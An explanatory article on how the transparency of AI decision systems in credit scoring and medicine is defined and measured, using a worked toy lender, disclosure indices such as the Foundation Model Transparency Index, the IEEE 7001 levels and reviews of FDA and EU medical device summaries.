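# Measuring the transparency of AI decisions in medicine, credit and other high-stakes domains

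## What does it mean for an AI decision to be transparent?

In the study of AI systems that help make decisions about people, transparency is the degree to which a particular person can find out what they need to know about how a system reaches its decisions. Lenders use such systems to screen loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort CVs, and public agencies to look for welfare fraud. The systems range from points tables that fit on one page to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. The people who want to understand them vary just as much, and much of the confusion in this field comes from writers using "transparency" to mean several different things.

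### From inputs to a decision

Most of these systems work in two steps. First, a model, which is a formula or a program, takes in facts about a case and produces a number called the score. In machine learning, developers obtain the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs agree well with the known outcomes of past cases. The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the lender refuses the loan, or the hospital calls the patient back for a biopsy. People choose the threshold and can change it without changing the model.

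Credit is the oldest large-scale example. Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for facts about an applicant, and have recently moved to more complex machine learning models (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) described how the US scoring company FICO built its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs included the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing such a simple method.

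An invented lender with an even plainer model makes the steps visible. Its formula is:

Risk score = 10 + 40·L·U + 25·H

L is 1 if the applicant made a late payment in the past year, U is 1 if they use more than 80% of their card limit, and H is 1 if their credit history is shorter than two years. Otherwise each is 0. The lender denies anyone who scores above 45. Three yes-or-no variables allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a table.

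| Late payment (L) | High card use (U) | Short history (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 35 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 35 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | deny |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 75 | deny |

An applicant with all three marks against her scores 75, and the lender turns her down. Explaining the refusal requires comparing her with somebody, called the reference profile. Here, the reference profile is an approved applicant with none of the three marks, who scores 10.

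Even this toy model has awkward properties. A late payment adds nothing unless card use is also high, because the formula multiplies the two. A short history adds 25 points but never changes a decision, because the applicants it affects score either 35, and would be approved anyway, or 75, and would be denied anyway. If the lender raised the threshold to 55, a short history would become decisive for the applicant at 75, because without it she would score 50 and get the loan. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone who knows the formula but not the threshold can't say why the lender refused her.

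A domain is high-stakes when a wrong decision can do serious harm to the person it concerns. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a more exact threshold. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or similarly significant impacts on them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. The rule can therefore apply to a scoring company that only supplies the score.

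A high-stakes decision can involve a small sum of money. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised a dispute that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In medicine, *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act puts stricter transparency duties on providers of devices whose malfunction can directly damage people's rights and well-being, including healthcare devices.

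### Where opacity comes from

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as credit scoring and spam filters. First, companies and states deliberately keep their methods secret. Second, many people lack the technical skill to read a model even when they have access to it. Third, machine learning, at the scale that makes it useful, produces models whose workings don't match the way people reason, even people with extensive training.

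The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The Austrian dispute involved the first two sources. Dun & Bradstreet invoked a trade secret and declined to tell the customer anything more. The Court of Justice ruled that national law may not have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. Instead, the company must give the disputed material to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. But the Court also held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so a company could end its secrecy entirely and still leave the customer unable to understand the decision.

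Disclosure and statistics courses do little to make complex systems transparent. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) gives the example of diagnostic systems that weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors across artificial neurons. Such a system contains no list of reasons in human terms to disclose.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that competent people with full access to a system might still lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with that day's data on that machine. For the invented lender, the formula above gives functional transparency. Structural transparency would include knowing whether the programmer's code treats card use of exactly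 80% as high. Run transparency would include knowing whether the late payment on file really belonged to this applicant.

A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others, as Creel's cases show. Cosmologists on one sky survey ran the same mathematical function in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. They had understood the algorithm, but the code that implemented it was faulty. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which reading the code will not reveal. Courts have used risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more often for the same offences, the bias enters through the data and can't be found by examining the algorithm or the code. For an applicant or a defendant, the run may well be the most useful thing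 to know about, since they can get a wrong entry in their file corrected.

Engineers can read a neural network's code and learned numbers and, for a small network at least, follow every neuron's response to one image. But this won't show them why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. In Creel's terms, they lack functional transparency about the learned rule, even though they understand the procedure that produced it.

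### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Lipton instead distinguishes between how a model works and what else it can tell us. Transparency, in Lipton's narrower sense, concerns only how the model works, and it has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, given the inputs and the model's parameters. (Researchers now also use "simulatability" for a measure of how well a person predicts the output from the model or explanation they see.) A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance a proof that it will converge on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these three levels.

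An interpretable model is one that a person can read and follow directly. The table above is about as interpretable as models get. Lipton warns that no family of models is always interpretable, because a rule list can run to thousands of lines and a decision tree can grow too deep for anyone to follow. Readable numbers can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so a reader who looked only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

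Creel objects to the simulatability test because following one input through to its output doesn't make the whole model transparent. Some paths are much easier to follow than others. With the invented lender, for example, anyone can verify that an applicant with no marks scores 10 without learning how late payments and card use interact.

The other option is to leave the model as it is and produce a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a decision after the model has been built. One much-cited method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. Without examining the model's internal workings, LIME fits a simple linear model to its outputs for inputs similar to one case, and lists the few factors that carried the most weight there. For a diagnosis of flu, the list might contain sneezing, headache and an absence of fatigue. This approach is attractive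 because it doesn't require developers to sacrifice predictive accuracy.

Lipton does not count such a list as transparency, while Creel considers it a partial form of functional transparency because it gives access to the factors that mattered for that one decision. Creel concedes that the original system never built a short linear model of symptoms. The disagreement is about more than terminology. The list teaches a doctor something true about the model only if it tracks what moved the output. Otherwise, the doctor learns something false and probably feels better informed. The list's value therefore depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents what the model did. Lipton compares unfaithful explanations to those of employers and colleges that have credited their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality when race or gender was at work.

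Most post-hoc explanations that people meet in practice are one of three types. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a user study based on requests for a higher credit limit, showed participants an attribution as a chart headed "What affected your score". The chart was for a fictional applicant whose score of 36 had led to a refusal. For the invented lender, an attribution would have to divide the 65 points that separate the denied applicant from the reference profile. A short history plainly accounts for 25. The other 40 appear only when a late payment and high card use coincide, so the method needs a rule for dividing them that the formula doesn't supply.

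A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. If the applicant had kept her card use at or below 80% of the limit, she would have scored 35 and received the loan. The Court of Justice pointed towards this kind of explanation when it suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have affected the result.

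A saliency map does for images roughly what an attribution does for a table of facts. It highlights the regions of an image, such as a chest X-ray, where a small change would most affect the output. The map holds only for that image, and Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

### Transparent to whom?

The discussion so far has treated transparency as a property of a model or an explanation. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers also use the word for what a person is in a position to know. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Creel discusses, used this second sense, defining a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't know everything relevant about it. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *LLM-FACETS*, a paper on tools for auditing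 language models. Raw probabilities in a terminal window may be transparent to an engineer, but they are useless to the compliance officer who has to certify that the model doesn't make up medical claims.

The relational reading is better for decisions about people, because the parties to a decision need to know different things. The denied applicant wants to know whether the lender's data about her are right and what she could change. An auditor needs the formula and a large batch of past decisions. A regulator needs to check that the lender's stated reasons are the ones its model used. In a hospital, a clinician wants to know how a device performs on patients like the one being treated, and the patient may only want to know whether a doctor looked at the scan. The engineering standard IEEE 7001 therefore sets separate levels of transparency for different groups. *AI Transparency in Practice*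 (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), written for the Mozilla Foundation, lists similar audiences and adds that explaining the model is only one part of transparency, which technical papers tend to miss. It may be more useful to know who is responsible for the decision and how to reach them.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that explanation methods are aimed mainly at technical staff and that technical detail alone gives a credit applicant nothing she can act on.

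Medicine has a semi-official definition. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), written by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines transparency as "the degree to which appropriate information about a device" is "clearly communicated to stakeholders". This information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The scientists had tested the wording at a public workshop in October 2021, where participants broadly agreed with it.

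This definition is sensible but has two weaknesses. First, it leaves open who decides what is "appropriate", and the groups at the workshop wanted different things. Patients' requests included a standard mark in their health record whenever a device with AI had played a part. Healthcare providers asked for performance figures for different populations and for notice of changes. Manufacturers asked for transparency that respected their proprietary needs. Second, the definition emphasizes communicating, which is only the sender's part of the exchange. Shick and colleagues report that much of the device information on the FDA's own website is written by or for manufacturers.

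Spagnolli and colleagues asked 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers in Europe to rate 24 possible information needs about healthcare AI. Respondents rated all 24 as relevant, and gave the highest ratings to the protection of personal data (4.72 out of 5), a person overseeing the device (4.45) and protection against intruders (4.43). The FDA scientists' list doesn't include data protection or security, and it includes oversight only if "intended use" is read generously. The groups also disagreed about the order, with health professionals ranking a device's connection to the regional health system 4th and patients ranking it 19th.

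Those group rankings may not be reliable. Each respondent rated only two needs, so only about ten health professionals rated each need, and the patients, recruited online, had an average age of 26. The broad result, that no single order of priorities suits everybody, seems more reliable than any particular rank.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups rated the importance of transparency features between 82 and 84 out of 100. But averaged over 13 features, only 47% of the users who answered yes or no said their tool offered the feature, compared with 65% of builders. Only 28% of users thought current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Some of the gap is probably because users don't know where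 to look. Only 29% of them knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, compared with 73% of builders. The survey covered generative AI, so it applies to loan and diagnosis models only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair.

People disagree about whether they want to be told that an AI system was involved. Every patient who responded in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of AI in prostate cancer diagnosis, wanted the pathology report to declare its use. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, which used focus groups and interviews, many patients regarded the software as the doctor's tool and no concern of theirs, while others wanted to know how far it had influenced the doctor's opinion. The form of the question may explain some of this difference,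 since it is easy to say yes to a declaration. Radiologists disagree too: of the 18 in *From resistance to reliance* (2026), ten thought that patients should be informed and able to consent, and five saw no need as long as a radiologist reviews the result.

People who do want to know tend to ask about their own case, and few of their requests concern how the model works internally. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know whether a finding on their scan came from the AI, and how accurate the AI was. In the public deliberations behind *Community perspectives on health AI*, people asked to be told up front which system was in use and why.

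### Four things to measure

Researchers can therefore measure at least four aspects of transparency, each with a different method. They can check what an organisation publishes against a fixed list, run its model on altered inputs to see how it behaves, compare the content of an explanation with the results of those runs, or quiz the people who receive the explanation on what they understood.

The Austrian case shows how much the four can differ. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. But the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice, the Vienna court handling the matter saw clear indications that the company's information was contrary to the facts. The customer had received a disclosure and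 an explanation of sorts, but neither matched what the system had done.

The court-appointed expert listed what the woman who had been scored would need: her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also included a list of scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Without these other scores, she would have the company's account of its method but no way to check it.

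None of the four measurements captures accountability, which requires a decision maker to justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A good result on one measurement also does not guarantee a good result on another. The invented lender could publish its full formula and still leave most applicants unable to understand it. It could keep the formula secret but send each applicant an accurate counterfactual. Or it could send the denied applicant a short, clear letter that gives her brief credit history as the reason. She would understand the letter, but if her history is 22 months long and she waits two months to reapply with the same late payment and card use, she will score 50 and be refused again.

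## How is disclosure turned into a score?

A disclosure score measures how much of a fixed list of information an organisation has disclosed. The scorers first choose the items on the list and decide what counts as evidence, which might be anything on the organisation's website or only its answers to a questionnaire. They grade each item, usually as 0 or 1, sometimes with half a point for a partial answer, and give each item a weight. They then add up the weighted grades and divide by the highest possible total. Finally, a second person grades the same material independently to see how often the two agree.

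With a grade g and a weight w for each of n items, the calculation is:

Score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the judgement goes into choosing the list of items and their weights. For example, the makers of two invented products that read chest X-rays might disclose different things. The maker of product A describes its intended use, training data and caveats (known weaknesses and situations to avoid). The maker of product B also describes its intended use, but otherwise concentrates on showing that the product works, through validation (tests on patients the model has not seen) and some results for subgroups such as women or older patients.

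| Item | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 1 | 1 |
| Training data | 1 | 0 |
| Validation | 0 | 1 |
| Subgroup results | 0 | 0.5 |
| Caveats | 1 | 0 |
| **Score, equal weights** | 3 of 5 = 60% | 2.5 of 5 = 50% |
| **Score, validation and subgroup results doubled** | 3 of 7 = 43% | 4 of 7 = 57% |

With equal weights, A leads. A hospital that cares mostly about performance might double the weight of validation and subgroup results, which would put B ahead even though neither company has disclosed anything new. Any weight above 1⅓ on those two items is enough to put B ahead. A would also lose its lead if a stricter grader gave it only half a point for its caveats. Choosing equal weights is itself a judgment, because it counts a paragraph of caveats as much as the evidence that the product works.

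### A pilot with three medical tools

Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, tried the method on three commercial tools. One detects a cancer in tissue images, one checks the placement of breathing or feeding tubes on X-rays, and one screens X-rays for cancer. Only the last was on sale at the time. For each tool, a data scientist who had helped develop it filled in an online questionnaire and then answered follow-up questions in a conference call. Two assessors graded 67 of the answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and every question counted equally.

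| Section (number of questions) | Tissue tool | Tube tool | X-ray cancer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use (8) | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Machine learning technology (12) | 66.7% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| Training data (24) | 68.8% | 62.5% | 60.4% |
| Legal and ethical considerations (8) | 62.5% | 37.5% | 56.3% |
| Technical validation (13) | 30.8% | 61.5% | 80.8% |
| Caveats (2) | 0.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
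| **Total (67)** | **59.0%** | **67.2%** | **67.2%** |

Two of the tools have the same total score for different reasons. The company behind the tube tool could share its source code but at first reported no caveats. The company behind the X-ray cancer tool kept its code and many details of its training data secret but was much more open about validation. Fehr and colleagues suspect that totals may not be comparable between tools.

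The tie also depends on weighting each section only by its number of questions. The training data section has 24 questions and the caveats section has two, so training data counts twelve times as much. Averaging the six section percentages instead would give the tube tool 65% and the X-ray cancer tool 74%.

The grading rule is also open to objection because part of the score measures how well a company did its work, which is worth knowing but is separate from transparency. The assessors gave 0 for a refusal to answer, for "don't know" and, in most cases, for "no". A company that admitted it had never compared its tool's performance across subgroups therefore got the same grade as one that refused to discuss the matter. The tube tool's developer disclosed that it had studied the model's uncertainty by reviewing wrong predictions with a clinician, but the assessors gave this answer 0 because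 they considered the method invalid.

The pilot was generous in giving companies credit for answers that patients can't look up. The companies' reports stayed confidential to protect business information, so the 67% reflects what two companies told the assessors.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known disclosure score covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which other companies build into their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, each worth one point. Of these items, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about the consequences.

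Seven companies wrote their own reports on their flagship model as of May 2025. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people then graded each item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 grades and settled the rest by discussion. If they had awarded points at random, at the same rate as in the final results, they would have agreed only about half the time.

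The companies then had a chance to respond. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 items, and their scores rose by 9.71 points before publication.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by two smaller companies that sell to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned only 15% of the points on average. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes, but none adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which a reader would need to know to trust the test results. Because the items are weighted equally, a company earns as much for publishing a change log as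 it would for disclosing that overlap.

A developer can sometimes earn a point without giving the public the information. Wan and colleagues introduced a rule that allows this when the developer would have to get the information from somebody else, which is fair to the developer. For example, a developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the cloud company it depends on.

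The average was 58 in 2024, but the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much openness declined, because both the index and the set of companies changed. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

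Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, which may be because they are more open. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as the model's weights (its learned numbers). Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these items, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than two to one, so filling in the form probably accounts for a good part of the difference. In 2025 the form also came with example answers, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their formatting. Skill at filling in the form can't fully explain IBM's score of 95, though, because IBM also disclosed things that no other company did, including its sources of licensed data.

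All of these points belong to developers. A bank could build a loan-screening tool on IBM's model and tell its applicants nothing.

### Levels for different groups

The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021 rates transparency separately for different groups of people instead of giving a single total. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each of five groups: users, the general public, the people who certify a system's safety, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the draft standard by members of its working group, adds a level 0 for no transparency. For each level, an assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has the required property.

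The draft levels for accident investigators are written for robots, but they can also be applied to the invented lender. Level 2 requires a log of inputs and outputs with dates and times. For the denied applicant, the log would contain her late payment, her high card use, her short history and the word "deny". Level 3 adds the system's high-level decisions and a standard format. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, so the entry would also need the threshold of 45 and a breakdown of her score of 75: 10 points that everyone gets, 40 for late payment combined with high card use, and 25 for the short history. An assessor would check a sample of entries for that breakdown. If it is missing, the lender does not reach level 4, regardless of what it has published on its website.

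The standard can be used both to specify a system's transparency and to assess it. Before building a system, its designers specify the level that each group needs, guided by an assessment of the ethical risks. Once the system exists, an assessor records the level it reaches for each group, and comparing the two sets of levels shows where it falls short. Suppose the lender's specification calls for level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators, and the assessor finds level 3 for both. The lender then knows that it needs to add reasons to its logs, which it could not have learned from an average of the levels.

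The minimum for compliance is very low. A system only has to reach level 1 for one group, which for a robot's users means having a manual. *IEEE P7001* warns that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. The groups also fit lending badly, because if the user is the loan officer, the refused applicant has no group of her own and has to count as a member of the public.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), helps with the choice of items. It provides a common vocabulary for what an organisation can disclose about a system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the model inside it and the datasets, and relates these to the needs of different groups. It has no grading scheme, but it separates things that scorers tend to treat as one. "Caveats" in the example above could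 mean uses that the maker rules out, limits on what the product can do, or biases in the data, and ISO/IEC gives each of these its own heading. Two graders using such a list are less likely to grade different things under the same name.

### What the number leaves out

None of this establishes that a disclosure is true. Fehr and colleagues could not verify the answers they graded. The IEEE draft does require information to be honest, but an assessor can confirm that a system gives reasons without confirming that they are the right ones. Agreement between graders doesn't show that a statement is true, because both are reading the same statement. Dun & Bradstreet's claim to have given the Austrian customer's data "equal weighting" could have earned a point on a checklist with an item about weighting, whether or not it was true.

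Published information also earns points whether or not anyone reads it. Most of the ordinary users surveyed by Smith and colleagues did not know of system cards, which are among the documents the index's researchers check when scoring. A product can also score 100% on all five items in the example without anyone learning how it reached any of its decisions, because the items describe the product in general and don't explain why one patient was called back and another sent home.

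Defenders of scoring usually say that it takes little effort and gives comparable, repeatable results. The pilot's questionnaire took each respondent at most 75 minutes, and nobody had to inspect a model. The index took its team a year, but automation may reduce the work. For the six companies without their own reports, the AI agent found additional information on an average of 13 items per company and missed information on eight. Experts still had to remove irrelevant results.

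Asking everyone the same questions makes the scores comparable, and the method works equally well for medical products on the market and for entries in public registers of government algorithms. The scoring is repeatable as long as the list of questions stays the same, but the index's own history shows that this is hard in a field that changes so fast. Asking also prompts companies to disclose more. In the 2024 edition, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 items.

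These are good arguments for keeping the lists, but they support the individual grades more than the totals. A hospital choosing between products A and B would be better off ignoring both percentages and checking the validation row, where A's maker has published nothing.

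## How much is disclosed about medical AI?

A hospital that wants to compare real products has to start with public documents, which leave out most of what it would need. In the United States, the main document is the summary that the FDA posts for each device it authorises. Several research teams have graded these summaries and given them low marks, but there is disagreement about what the low marks mean.

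*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which only requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That older device may have reached the market the same way.

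### What the FDA's summaries contain

Mehta and colleagues (2025) graded the summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 1970 and December 2024. They looked for 17 kinds of information about how makers developed their models and how well the models perform, and called the total the AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting (ACTR) score. The average device scored 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries contained no performance metric, such as the share of sick patients the device detects, and nearly half reported no clinical study.

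To encourage makers to do better, the FDA issued ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. It drew them up with the Canadian and British regulators, and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) describes them. Mehta and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.88 points afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The rise is probably real, but it amounts to less than one extra item per device, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the principles from other changes in those years. The principles are also only advice. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 calls transparency and explainability "important factors" but requires neither, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*.

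Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* and counted 55.8% as giving specific information about the algorithm. That standard was generous, because a summary only had to mention machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks (a common design for analysing images), and a hospital learns almost nothing from that. Another 28.6% of the summaries used only basic AI terms, and 15.6% gave no detail about AI, even though every device is on the FDA's own list of AI devices. Fewer than one in five referred to prospective validation, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the patients' data.

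Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, all but 23 of them through the 510(k) route. They report items separately instead of adding them up into a total score, so readers can see which ones are missing.

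| Item in the FDA summary | Devices | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity (share of sick patients detected) | 166 | 24.0% |
| Performance by subgroup | 60 | 8.7% |
| Potential risks to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 31 | 4.5% |
| A randomised trial | 6 | 0.9% |
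| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 | 0.4% |

The body of the paper is a better source for this study's figures than the abstract, where the percentages don't all have the same denominator. The abstract gives the six randomised trials as 1.6%, which is their share of the 368 devices with a stated study design. It also says that 385 devices (53.3%) lacked a sample size, but 385 is 55.7% of 691. The body gives the number lacking a sample size as 368, which is 53.3%.

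About 27% of 510(k) devices reported a safety assessment, compared with 11 of the 20 De Novo devices and two of the three with premarket approval. The paper's comparison of the three routes presents the shares that did not report one (72.8%, 45.0% and 33.3%) as the shares that did. The corrected figures are in the order one would expect, since the stricter routes require more evidence.

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people and the range was 5 to 374,160. Of the 60 devices with subgroup results, 17 had results by race or ethnicity and one had results by skin tone. Performance figures by race or ethnicity were therefore available for about one in forty of all the devices reviewed.

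Lin and colleagues also found that reporting had improved on some items and worsened on others. Among devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 19.3% had subgroup results, up from 2.5% before. But the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. An average like the ACTR score can rise despite a fall of this kind. The share of devices with a peer-reviewed publication also dropped, from 43.7% to 31.9%, although newer devices have had less time to attract research.

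The FDA's other databases record some of the problems that emerge after a device goes on sale, which a summary written before launch could not have included. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events, covering 36 devices. Most were malfunctions, but there were 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 40 devices 113 times, and 85 of those recalls concerned software problems, including scans saved to the wrong patient's record and wrong doses of medication. The small number of devices with reports is weak evidence that the others are safe, because somebody has to notice that the software was at fault and then report it.

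### Fourteen products sold in Europe

European buyers have had even less information. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) adapted the questionnaire from the earlier pilot with three medical tools, but this time they used only public sources. They examined 14 radiology products from 13 companies, all on sale in the EU in January 2023 and all in Class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category for devices that can influence serious medical decisions. They searched company websites, a catalogue of radiology AI, open-access papers and the EU's device database, EUDAMED. The first author then graded the answers to 55 questions as 0, 0.5 or 1.

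The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The German breast-screening product Vara came first. SenseCare Lung Pro, which detects lung nodules and pneumonia, came last with 3.5 points out of 55.

| Information | Products with at least part of it (of 14) |
|---|---|
| What goes into the model and what comes out | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
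| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Consent of the people whose data trained it | 4 |
| Limits on use for particular demographic groups | 4 |
| Potential harm from errors | 1 |
| Monitoring for bias | 0 |

The companies disclosed most about what their products do and how well they do it, and least about what might go wrong. EUDAMED listed only four of the 14 products, and its entries contained nothing about design, development or testing. The FDA posts a summary for every device, and although this system has gaps, it gives American buyers a better starting point.

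The method probably made the scores somewhat too low. The researchers spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website. They also excluded papers behind a paywall and papers without an author from the company, because they wanted first-hand information that anyone could read. These exclusions suit a measure of the company's own openness, but an independent hospital's evaluation, which may well be the best evidence a buyer could get, did not count towards a product's score. The three lowest-scoring products had no qualifying paper, so the score partly reflects whether a company publishes in journals.

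Other evidence suggests that the shortage of papers was not limited to these 14. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a review by van Leeuwen and colleagues, who found peer-reviewed performance information for only 36 of 100 AI products on the European market. For half of those 36, the research showed at least some potential clinical impact. Both European counts are several years old, and companies may have published more since.

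### Three devices out of 1,357

Accuracy figures don't show whether patients do better. An AI that reads scans can find more small tumours without saving any lives, for example if many of the tumours would never have caused harm. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on patient outcomes for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

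They ran an automated search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for device names combined with outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. They then collected the trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, looked up those trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and searched for papers citing the same numbers.

Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, had a registered trial. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a linked peer-reviewed paper. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient benefit. In three it was a feature of the process, such as workflow efficiency, and in the other three it was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function.

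Three is a minimum, because the search for trials depended on links in the FDA's pages and could miss a trial that a university hospital began after the device went on sale. The count also left out trials that recorded deaths as a secondary measure. The figure of 12 published devices is narrower still, because it covers only papers tied to a registered trial. Lin and colleagues searched by device and company name, accepted any analysis of performance, and found peer-reviewed research for 272 of their 691 devices. The 12 make up fewer than 1% of AI devices, but the share with any published research is much higher.

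The finding about patient outcomes is more robust. Even if the search missed 90% of such trials, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of the devices. Lin and colleagues also found only three devices with patient outcomes when they read the FDA summaries of an earlier, smaller group.

### Missing evidence and unpublished evidence

If the FDA summary for a chest X-ray product contains no results for women, the company may never have compared its results for men and women. Or it may have made the comparison and then kept it private, sent it to the FDA in a file that the public can't see, or published it in a journal. The evidence is missing only if nobody made the comparison, but a grader who reads only the summary would give 0 in every case.

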